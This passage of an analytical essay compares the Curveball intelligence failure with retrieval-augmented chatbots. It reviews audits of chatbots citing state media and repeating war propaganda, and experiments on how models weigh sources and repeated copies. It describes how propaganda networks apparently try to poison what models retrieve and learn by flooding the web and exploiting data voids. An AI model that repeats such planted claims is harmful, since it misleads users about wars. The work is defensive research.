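Doubts about Curveball circulated inside the CIA for more than two years. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identified as British intelligence, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his reporting. Drumheller says a BND officer told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball was "crazy" and probably a fabricator. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany cabled that nobody had been able to verify his information.

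The day before Powell's speech, the doctor who had met Curveball emailed his concerns to a supervisor. The supervisor replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*, he added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if the doctor honestly had reservations. There is no sign that anyone sent such a warning.

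Tenet and McLaughlin deny that anyone warned them that Curveball might be a fabricator. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin so in person shortly before Powell's speech and raised the problem with Tenet by phone the night before it. McLaughlin does not remember the meeting, and his calendar has no record of it. Tenet agrees that he called Drumheller but says he only wanted a phone number. In ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion* (2007), Tenet called the accusation that he had knowingly misled Powell "repugnant" and said he never received a letter in which the head of the BND wrote that he could not verify Curveball's claims.

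James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, supports parts of both accounts. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (2005), he recalls "yelling and screaming" about Curveball. But he says he did not tell Tenet about his own doubts, because he learned only after the invasion how much depended on this source.

The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts, but not that he had heard them in full. It found that the criticism softened when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts. Prados considers the two leaders' statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence. He also reports Tenet's claim that the BND officer, asked years later, denied using the word "fabricator". According to Tenet, the officer said he had warned only that Curveball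 was a single source whom nobody could verify. Even that milder warning was incompatible with high confidence in Curveball's reports.

### The fabrication notice without a recall

In the case of the defector from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), the DIA did catch the false source. The INC was an umbrella group of exiles under Ahmad Chalabi that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In February 2002 its Washington office introduced the DIA to an Iraqi major, whom the Senate committee calls Source Two. The officer who questioned him thought he was embellishing and that someone had coached him. Yet Defense HUMINT's March report left out those suspicions and described him as a first-time source "who is considered reliable", when a source with no record should have received an F.

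The major passed a polygraph test. Orton recounts that he then took part in a media event for the INC against the DIA's instructions, and the DIA broke off contact. In May 2002 the DIA issued a *fabrication notice*, a warning that a source invented its reports, but it did not issue a recall, which would have withdrawn the report.

The notice went out as a separate message, and nobody attached it to the March report, so analysts who found the report in their files still saw its source described as reliable. To avoid using the major's information, they had to remember the notice and recognise which reports came from him, which was not always clear from the text. By July his information was back in finished intelligence, and it then went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but later said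 he had not realised that the passage came from the major.

The commission blamed the procedure for the failure, while Tenet said in his 2004 speech that analysts had "missed a notice". A procedure that depends on every analyst's memory will fail sooner or later. Defense HUMINT later began to reissue a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic record of which finished papers had relied on which sources, so they could withdraw a report without knowing what else needed correcting. Nobody had yet recalled or corrected the report from the asylum seeker who took back his story in October 2003.

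### How much the exiles mattered

The commission concluded that Curveball had no connection to Chalabi's group, the INC, and that the group had not shaped his reports. Many people had assumed that the INC sent him, especially since his brother had worked as a bodyguard for Chalabi. The commission counted two INC sources in the estimate, the major and a man who described a supposed nuclear site. It judged that both were fabricators and that their effect on the overall assessments was negligible.

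The Senate committee was harsher on the INC in September 2006. Mazzetti (2006), in *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, reports that the committee concluded the group had tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors. The committee also found that INC sources had directly influenced the estimate's judgments on mobile laboratories and the nuclear programme. It had too little evidence to say whether Curveball had ties to the group, so it did not go as far as the commission in clearing the INC of a connection to him.

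Seven Democrats and two Republicans approved these conclusions. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, and four Republican colleagues dissented, writing that INC information "played little role" in the agencies' judgments about Iraq's weapons. Orton, who defends the INC, quotes passages from the same Senate document stating that the INC's sources showed no sign of lying and that the judgment would probably have stood without the major. He presents these passages as the investigation's findings, but they conflict with the majority's conclusion and sound much more like the dissent.

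The dissenters have a good case on the narrow question, because the analysts had about a hundred reports from Curveball and would probably have reached the same conclusion without the major. But the major's report still did harm by making a single source look like several. The dissent also doesn't cover information that went directly to politicians. Kerr, in *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, notes that an INC memorandum of June 2002 listed officials in the offices of the defence secretary and the vice president as recipients of the INC's intelligence. Rockefeller (2006), the committee's senior Democrat, complains in his speech *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* that the majority voted down requests to investigate that channel.

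The INC also supplied good information. According to Orton, the DIA found its material on Iraq's internal security services largely accurate, and its help in identifying hospitals "highly useful" for avoiding bombing them. Another INC source claimed to be a nuclear engineer but described reactors that do not exist, and seemed to be checking notes during his frequent trips to the bathroom. The DIA dropped him without issuing a report. A single grade for everything from the INC would have been wrong for either the hospital information or the reactor claims.

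The two fabricators also had different motives. The INC wanted a war, so its claims about weapons deserved suspicion from the start. Curveball apparently wanted a residence permit, so an analyst who looked only for political motives would have found no reason for him to lie.

### Parallels with a retrieval system

What follows is an analogy. The Curveball case can show where a retrieval-augmented model might go wrong, but not how often one does.

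The first risk is that an intermediary may pass on claims without checking them. A search company may assume the model will judge whether a page is true, while the model treats a high rank as a sign that somebody has already checked the page, so neither checks it. Summaries can also hide that a claim is secondhand. If one model summarizes a page for another, "he heard that 12 people died" can become "12 people died", and the second model doesn't have the original text to check. Designers could pass on the original sentence with its source, and mark whether that source saw the event or heard about it.

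Detail can also make a false report seem reliable, and it is easier to fabricate now than it was in 2000. Curveball needed an engineering education and many months of interviews, but a language model can write a false report of an air strike, with grid references and serial numbers, in seconds. These details are useful mainly when someone can check them against evidence the writer did not control, such as the satellite images of the wall.

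The fabrication notice perhaps has the closest counterpart in retrieval-augmented systems. Suppose a newspaper withdraws a story about a massacre and publishes a correction on a new page. The old story may remain in the search index and on sites that copied it, and it may match a user's question better than the correction does. Adding the correction to the index as a separate document would repeat the DIA's mistake of May 2002. The system should instead attach the withdrawal to the story and to every copy it can trace, so that searches return them with the warning. It would also need to record which answers used the story, because users who have already read those answers would not otherwise see the correction.

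Retrieval systems have one advantage over the analysts of 2002. The CIA kept many of its doubts about Curveball from other agencies, but corrections and exposés of unreliable outlets are often public, and a model can search for them before relying on a source. The pages that chatbots cite about current wars give some indication of whether they run such searches.

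## What chatbots retrieve and cite about current wars

Researchers outside the AI companies study what chatbots retrieve and cite about current wars by asking them prepared questions and examining the answers and links. With this method, researchers cannot see the search terms a chatbot used or the pages it found and discarded. Their audits also measure different things under similar names, since a chatbot can cite a state outlet without repeating its false claim, and vice versa.

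For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, repeating each one, and collected 416 answers. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) linked to the Pravda network, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation. About a third presented it as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which makes an invented story seem more credible than it is.

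Twenty-one answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, 17 of them without relying on a Pravda link. Of the four chatbots, Copilot supplied almost all the links to Pravda, but Gemini endorsed false claims most often, so ranking them by Pravda links would not have identified the most misleading one.

### How often chatbots cite state media

For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and got 300 responses. Each of five topics had a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question. On military recruitment, the neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers. The biased question assumed it was and asked when Ukraine would surrender. The malicious question, posed as if by a journalist, asked for examples of Ukraine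 grabbing men off the street.

Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 per cent of the responses. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for malicious ones. Each of these three rates comes from 100 responses to only five questions, asked in five languages, so one unusual question could change the result substantially. Only two links in the whole set led to the Pravda network.

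ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, and nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. The number Grok cited stayed about the same however the question was worded. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer.

These percentages count sources whether or not the answer agreed with them. Not every malicious question asks for a falsehood. The one that led ChatGPT to the reposted RT article was about Ukrainian war crimes, which verified sources also cover.

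*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, gives a much higher figure. In late 2025 FDD staff asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and found "state-aligned" media in 57 per cent of responses. ISD counted only Russian sources, but FDD's category also includes Chinese and Turkish outlets and Al Jazeera, which Qatar largely funds. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52 per cent of the time, so the total may depend heavily on whether it is classed as state-aligned. FDD also ended every prompt with "Cite your sources", which could have increased the number of links.

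In one of FDD's examples, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50 per cent of the Gaza Strip and linked to two pages whose headlines gave 70 and 81 per cent. FDD treats this as a factual divergence caused by state-aligned sources. But the 70 per cent referred to "no-go zones", and the 81 per cent included land under displacement orders, so the three figures may measure different things. ChatGPT should have explained this.

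Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, describes a larger audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, health and other subjects. Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 per cent of the time, then used them to score the responses. State-controlled foreign outlets appeared in 15 per cent of all responses and 35 per cent of those on foreign policy. ChatGPT and Grok had higher rates on foreign policy, at 51 and 44 per cent.

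ChatGPT cited state media but was still the most accurate of the four chatbots, with a factual error in about 9 per cent of its responses across all subjects. Claude had the best average score for source quality but made errors in 41 per cent of its responses. The quality of a chatbot's sources is evidently a poor guide to whether its answers are right. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic asked to review the data behind the audit, and the other three companies did not comment.

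### How often chatbots repeat false claims

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false narratives. China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread all 15 since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published that August, reports that the researchers asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each narrative. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

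About three-quarters of the answers passed. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise. In another answer, ChatGPT noted that figures for a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An audit that only counted links to state media could have marked this answer down, although readers need to know where a number comes from.

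Meta AI did worse when the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines, counting only answers that did nothing to challenge the falsehood as failures. A search page failed only if every relevant link repeated the false claim uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links themselves, though Google's summaries debunked most of the claims and Microsoft Bing's did not. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half the questions,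 so its score is based on few answers.

Google objected that many "so-called 'failed' responses" had offered useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is partly fair, because thirty questions about known falsehoods are not enough to measure how often ordinary users are misled, though they can be used to test how products handle the same difficult material. The first is weaker in a case like Meta AI's, since many readers would stop before the sixth paragraph.

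### NewsGuard's changing measure

NewsGuard has published its own audits since 2024. Their headline figures look like a series, but the questions and the scoring changed:

| Audit | Claims tested | What counted against the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, ten chatbots | Russian disinformation | Repeating the claim, with or without a disclaimer | 32% |
| August 2024, ten chatbots | False claims in the news | Giving false information | 18% |
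| August 2025, ten chatbots | False claims in the news | Giving false information | 35% |
| August 2026, ten Western chatbots | Pro-China false claims | Failing to debunk, including refusals | 24% |
| August 2026, seven Chinese chatbots | Pro-China false claims | Failing to debunk, including refusals | 53% |

Only the figures for August 2024 and August 2025 are directly comparable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that false answers nearly doubled, but by NewsGuard's count the chatbots also declined 31 per cent of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose less, from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent. Correct answers also rose, from 51 per cent of all prompts to 65. Whether this was an improvement overall depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

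How refusals are scored can greatly change an audit's result. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the raw counts for the first audit, which Lawfare dates to July 2024. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated the false claim, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. NewsGuard counted the refusals as free of misinformation. Had it counted them as failures, as it did in 2026, the failure rate would have been 57 per cent instead of 32.

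The drop from 35 per cent in 2025 to 24 per cent in 2026 is therefore no evidence that chatbots improved. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) attribute the gap between Chinese and Western chatbots mainly to refusals on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan leaves the user uninformed but does not tell them anything false.

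### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of how chatbots handle claims from one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral about them in English, German and French.

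Of 3,000 responses, 52 per cent rejected the claims in some way, and 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Another 16.6 per cent served the foundation's purpose because they endorsed a claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation's article as evidence for the claim that Ukraine used the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

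OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant, which has reasoning built in. The results therefore apply more to cheap models that other companies build into their products than to the best public chatbots.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders separately tested how chatbots respond when a user asks for sanctioned media directly. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), all three chatbots summarised articles from such outlets on request, often without mentioning the sanctions, while Meta AI refused. This matters for enforcing the sanctions, but it does not show that a chatbot would choose the same outlets for a user who only asked about the war.

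### Models without a search engine

Some errors come from training rather than retrieval. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, a government-funded body, released a benchmark that isolates these errors by testing models without web search, as gentic.news reports. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*, 60 models answered 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian narratives, and each answer received a score from 1 (repeating Russian talking points) to 5.

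Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a test that aims to measure whether models avoid taking positions on subjects that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. This is close to measuring accuracy but not identical, since a belligerent's narrative may include true statements. Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The judge was also a Claude model, Opus 4.5. Experts at Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated its scoring, but a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

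Training may also explain why the language of a question matters in some audits and not in others. Maristany de las Casas found that chatbots cited Russian sources about equally often in five western European languages. NewsGuard, in an audit summarised by the Social Science Research Council, found failure rates of 55 per cent in Russian and 51 per cent in Chinese, against 43 per cent in English. Euronews (2026) reports that the Policy Genome project also found that language affected answers about the war in Ukraine. State media dominate much of the available text in Russian and Chinese, which NewsGuard tested and Maristany de las Casas did not.

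Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* offers direct evidence for this explanation. It found that Chinese state-produced news was 41 times more common in a typical set of training text than Chinese-language Wikipedia. Adding more state text to a model's training data changed its answers. Blocking state websites at the search stage would not remove what a model has already learned from state text during training.

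### War footage and the effect of a correction

When war broke out between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many users of X asked its chatbot Grok whether footage was real. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport reached 6.8 million views, and Grok replied to questions about it 312 times, sometimes confirming and denying the damage within the same minute. At first, 31 per cent of its replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Then a community note, a correction written by X users, appeared under the post. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later replies still called it real.

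Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested more systematically how corrections affect chatbots' answers. From February 2026, just before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim, then asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, several of them about the war with Iran. For example, Grok and one Gemini model treated a fake image of a children's funeral as real.

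Some errors disappeared after Full Fact published its fact check. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window changed its answer, but Grok kept accepting a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of their consumer products, and OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. Other outlets may also have published corrections in the meantime, so Full Fact's article did not necessarily cause every change, though the evidence that it did is stronger where a model cited it.

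### Flooding or data voids

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how the Pravda network gets material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels past sanctions by copying and translating it. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers to relevant questions. It concluded that Russia was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with text for them to absorb. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* cites American analysts who believe the network targeted AI rather than human readers.

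There is some evidence of such an intention. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* quotes leaked documents about a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and shape the information AI systems will later have about the war. But the documents don't show that the plan worked, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

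Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the citations better than flooding does. Of their 13 questions, three concerned broad, well-known claims that major news organisations had already debunked, five were very specific questions from NewsGuard, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They reason that if flooding had worked, links to Pravda should have appeared for all kinds of question. Instead, 20 of the 34 links came from the questions about obscure stories and 14 from NewsGuard's questions. None of the 96 answers about the well-known claims linked to Pravda.

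This is good evidence against the idea that Pravda has changed the models' general beliefs through training, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it influences their answers by flooding search results. Even if the flooding worked, Reuters and the BBC would outrank Pravda's pages on a famous claim, and Pravda's pages would rank first only on an obscure one, so both explanations predict the same pattern. The authors reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything. But a network that publishes everything will fill many voids without targeting them.

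A fabricated story also creates its own information void, because no reporter covers a laboratory accident that never happened. At first, the only pages about it come from the people who made it up. They need just one page to be the only source, and flooding the web only adds copies of it.

FDD found one case that a data void does not easily explain. When its staff asked for the latest casualty figures in the Ukraine war, Claude cited Pravda, although thousands of better-known pages discuss the subject. The first 100 Google results for the same question contained no Pravda page. According to FDD, Claude searches with Brave, not Google, which might explain the difference. Reliable casualty figures are also scarce, so a model searching for a recent number may cite any page that gives one.

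The Demos study points towards deliberate design. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who co-wrote the study, counts 437 different links across a group of sites that support one another, so that one source looks like many. He adds that 98 per cent of the pages the researchers checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical post on the blog flyingpenguin, replies that a common WordPress plugin produces this setting by default, and that Demos's own page announcing the report has it too. If so, the setting's likelihood ratio as evidence of design is close to 1, because ordinary sites also have it. The interlinked copies are better evidence of a plan, but they do not show that the plan caused the chatbots' answers.

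NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are abundant and reliable ones are sparse. The evidence so far most plausibly suggests that chatbots are vulnerable on questions with few good pages, and that the falsehood a user sees depends on who has published on those questions. A large effect from the Pravda network in particular remains unproven. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the number of propaganda pages while keeping the amount of reliable coverage the same.

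### Leading questions, reposts and blocked crawlers

The wording of a question can bias the search terms and then lead the model to accept a false premise. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) audits six commercial chatbots on recent news. According to its abstract, as reproduced by OpenTrain, models that answered 88 to 96 per cent of well-formed questions correctly answered only 19 to 70 per cent correctly when the questions contained a subtle false premise.

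Auditors who write many leading questions will therefore report more failures. Such questions are realistic, because a person who has just seen a rumour tends to ask why the event happened rather than whether it did. But auditors should report the results for leading and neutral questions separately, as ISD does. ISD's figure of 11 per cent for neutral questions also shows that leading questions do not explain all the failures.

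In another case of reposting besides the Azerbaijani copy of RT's article, DeepSeek cited VT Foreign Policy, a site that spreads material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Maristany de las Casas also found Grok quoting pro-Russian influencers on X who often amplify RT, but did not count them as state-attributed sources. The 18 per cent is therefore a minimum for material that originated with the Russian state, but not for false claims.

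Reliable publishers sometimes block AI systems from retrieving their pages. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 per cent of major news sites did so. They have good commercial reasons, since people may not visit an article that a chatbot has summarised for them. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions and leave their pages open. If a fact-checker blocks crawlers, a chatbot may be unable to read its correction. Full Fact's results suggest that this could matter a good deal for a new rumour, which may have only one correction online.

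Even if a model opened more sites, it would be unclear how it uses good and bad pages when it has both. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or it may have found nothing better on those questions and would have failed anyway. Auditors of public chatbots cannot tell which explanation is right because they do not control which pages the search returns.

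## How language models weigh sources when nobody tells them how

To test how a model uses reliable and unreliable pages, researchers give it documents that disagree, change only the name of the source, and measure how the answer changes. Nearly all of these experiments concern peacetime or invented subjects, so applying their results to war is an inference.

Early work studied the text of sources and ignored who wrote them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether antidepressants work better than a placebo. A paragraph's relevance to the question swayed the models far more than the signs of trustworthiness people look for, such as scientific references.

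### Two tables and an invented registry

To find out whose evidence models follow, Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each question came with two tables about an invented person, building, company or other entity, and the tables differed in a single detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. There were 7,440 such pairs, and one author checked that the alternatives were plausible.

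The sources were invented too. They included the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers with made-up towns in their names, people with ordinary-sounding names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The models' training therefore could not have supplied the right answer or a newspaper's reputation.

The model had to choose answer A or answer B, and the researchers read off the probability it assigned to each. They did this once without naming any sources and once with the names, then subtracted:

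source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns answer A a probability of 52 per cent when neither table has a source, and 70 per cent when table A comes from the registry and table B from a social media user. The preference for the registry is 18 percentage points. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any bias the model has towards one of the dates regardless of source. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because many models strongly favoured one position. "Preference" here means only this change in probability and does not imply that a model has opinions.

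### Governments first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the overall ranking was governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. The order varied somewhat between models, but 11 of the 13 ranked governments and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Rewording the instructions did not change the overall ranking.

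The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models were not just reacting to a big number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

Without sources, the two tables gave the models no reason to choose one answer over the other. Yet when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. Seven gave it less than 4 per cent probability, with or without named sources. The highest probability was 59 per cent, from a Qwen model given no source information. Naming the sources made some models more likely to abstain and others less likely.

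When asked which of two sources is more credible, a model does not always name the one it favours in practice. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 of them, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it went in the opposite direction. These results are a reason for caution about using models to rate news outlets, and auditors should test a model on actual conflicts between documents.

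### When the government is a party to the war

Preferring a government source makes sense for Sarah Kim's date of birth, because a civil registry holds the records and has little reason to falsify them. A defence ministry that denies hitting a hospital may also hold the relevant records, but it has a strong reason to lie. If a model carried over its preference from registries to defence ministries, it would favour one side in the war on the questions where that side has the most to hide.

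It is unknown whether models do this, because the experiment included no armies or wars. Training data drawn from much of the web contains many accounts of governments lying in wartime, which may well reduce a model's preference for a ministry it recognises. The risk is probably greater with obscure official bodies whose names sound like those of registries, such as a newly created "civil administration" in occupied territory.

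The ranking would also work badly for other wartime sources. A resident who filmed a strike would rank near the bottom as an individual, even if nobody else was there. Two belligerent governments that contradict each other would rank equally, so the model could choose between them by a weaker cue, such as the number of followers. None of the four source types corresponds to a monitoring group, so we cannot infer from the experiment where one would rank.

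Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking they found. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but they write that no ranking is perfect in every context, that outside interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people can be more credible than an official account.

Models can adjust their source preferences to the subject, at least in some fields. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached the names of journals and conferences to research papers with equivalent content. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19 per cent when it was computer vision. The adjustment was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects. A wartime system would need to make this adjustment for news sources, because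 the reliability of a source such as a ministry also depends on the subject.

### A second copy counts more than a second source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government's claim against a social media claim that appeared more than once or had more than one supporter. They compared the results with the same conflict without the extra support:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
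|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 34 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30 points |
| One table, naming two users as its sources | 6 points |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, they all kept to the government's claim. Once the text appeared twice, attributing the copies to two people added only about 4 points, so the models were reacting mainly to the repetition.

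A second copy of a claim moved the models most, even though a repost adds no evidence. A careful reader would give more weight to a single article stating that two hospitals separately counted the same number of dead, because the two counts corroborate each other. A model might give that article little credit because the number appears only once. The models' 6-point shift for two anonymous accounts is defensible, since the accounts may well be copying each other, but the 30-point shift for one user's repeated claim is not.

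The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Real copies are seldom identical, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested paraphrases. Four models answered disputed yes-or-no questions, then received up to ten documents that contradicted their answers. They changed their answers in 63 to 68 per cent of cases when the documents were different, and in 70 to 77 per cent when the documents were reworded versions of a single one. The documents carried no source names, so the models could not tell from labels whether the authors were independent. For the largest model, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew.

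Some of this difference may come from how the documents were written. A language model produced the paraphrases, while the other documents were paragraphs taken from web pages. Naphade's automated judges rated most of them as weak evidence. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text generated by a language model. A fairer test would have a model rewrite the other documents as well.

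The effect of paraphrases also shrank when the models started with one document on each side. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models did not do so consistently. This suggests that searching for the other side's account before answering is an easy precaution for wartime questions. Llama was also 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its first answer when the document supporting it came before the opposing one, so a search engine's ranking may influence the answer even when the model reads every page.

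### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the repetition effect by training Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested. A fixed copy of the model, the "teacher", saw each pair of conflicting tables once. A second copy, the "student", saw the same pair with one table repeated, and training pushed its probabilities towards the teacher's. A smaller part of the training kept the student close to the teacher when nothing was repeated.

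The researchers trained the student on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on governments and social media users, with a prompt that told it to consider credibility. When a government's claim competed with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 (79.2 per cent). The student kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. After training, repetition was therefore no longer strong enough, on average, to reverse the preference.

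The method makes a model consistent with its original preferences, even if those preferences are bad. A student model that learned from a teacher model biased towards government ministries would keep that bias and resist repeated copies of the opposing account. Training also made the model respond to two tables from different users more as it would to one table naming both. In a war, the model could therefore ignore a monitor and a hospital that had reached the same figure separately.

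The authors acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked as well in this experiment. But on the open web it is hard to tell which pages are copies, and deleting them without considering their source could remove the original and keep the repost.

All these results come from forced-choice questions in English, answered without step-by-step reasoning. The conflicting details were equally plausible, whereas rival accounts of an air strike often are not. Current models are also far more capable than any of the 13 tested. The repetition experiment therefore identifies a weakness to test for, but its percentages should not be applied to current chatbots.

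### The name above the article

With real news outlets, models have associations with the names as well as the type of source. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about American and world news from 2024. Each came with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet on the same event. The researchers counted which articles the models cited:

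citation preference = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (all citations) × 100

Every model cited the left-leaning article more often, with scores from 5.0 for a small Qwen model to 10.6 for a larger one, and 9.2 for GPT-4o. The difference is modest, since a score of 10 means 55 citations of the left-leaning article for every 45 of the other. The preference shrank substantially when the researchers removed the outlets' names, and almost reversed when they swapped the names without changing the articles. Conventional search methods showed little or no preference for either side on the same articles.

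GPT-4o correctly identified an outlet's political leaning in 99.8 per cent of cases from its name alone, but in only 64 per cent from the text of the article. The models may still be choosing outlets for their reputation rather than their politics. If the left-leaning outlets in the sample also had better reputations for accuracy, a preference for reputation would produce the same results.

Khan and colleagues got similar results from twelve models that chose among left, centre and right articles on 3,855 events. Swapping the labels changed which articles the models picked, and right-leaning stories were picked more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The smallest models had weak preferences, possibly because they had learned less about the outlets.

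Both teams also told the models not to be biased. The instruction had little effect in Khan and colleagues' experiment, though it sometimes strengthened the preference. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, it strengthened the preference in nearly all cases. Perhaps the instruction draws the models' attention to the outlets but gives no guidance on how to judge them.

Using the name is not a mistake in itself, since the letter in the Admiralty Code also grades the source. Dai and colleagues reject removing the names because that would make it harder for a model to tell reputable journalism from unverified pages. But a model can trust a false name as much as a real one, so a text that borrowed a name, as the fake *Le Point* video did, would benefit from the same preference.

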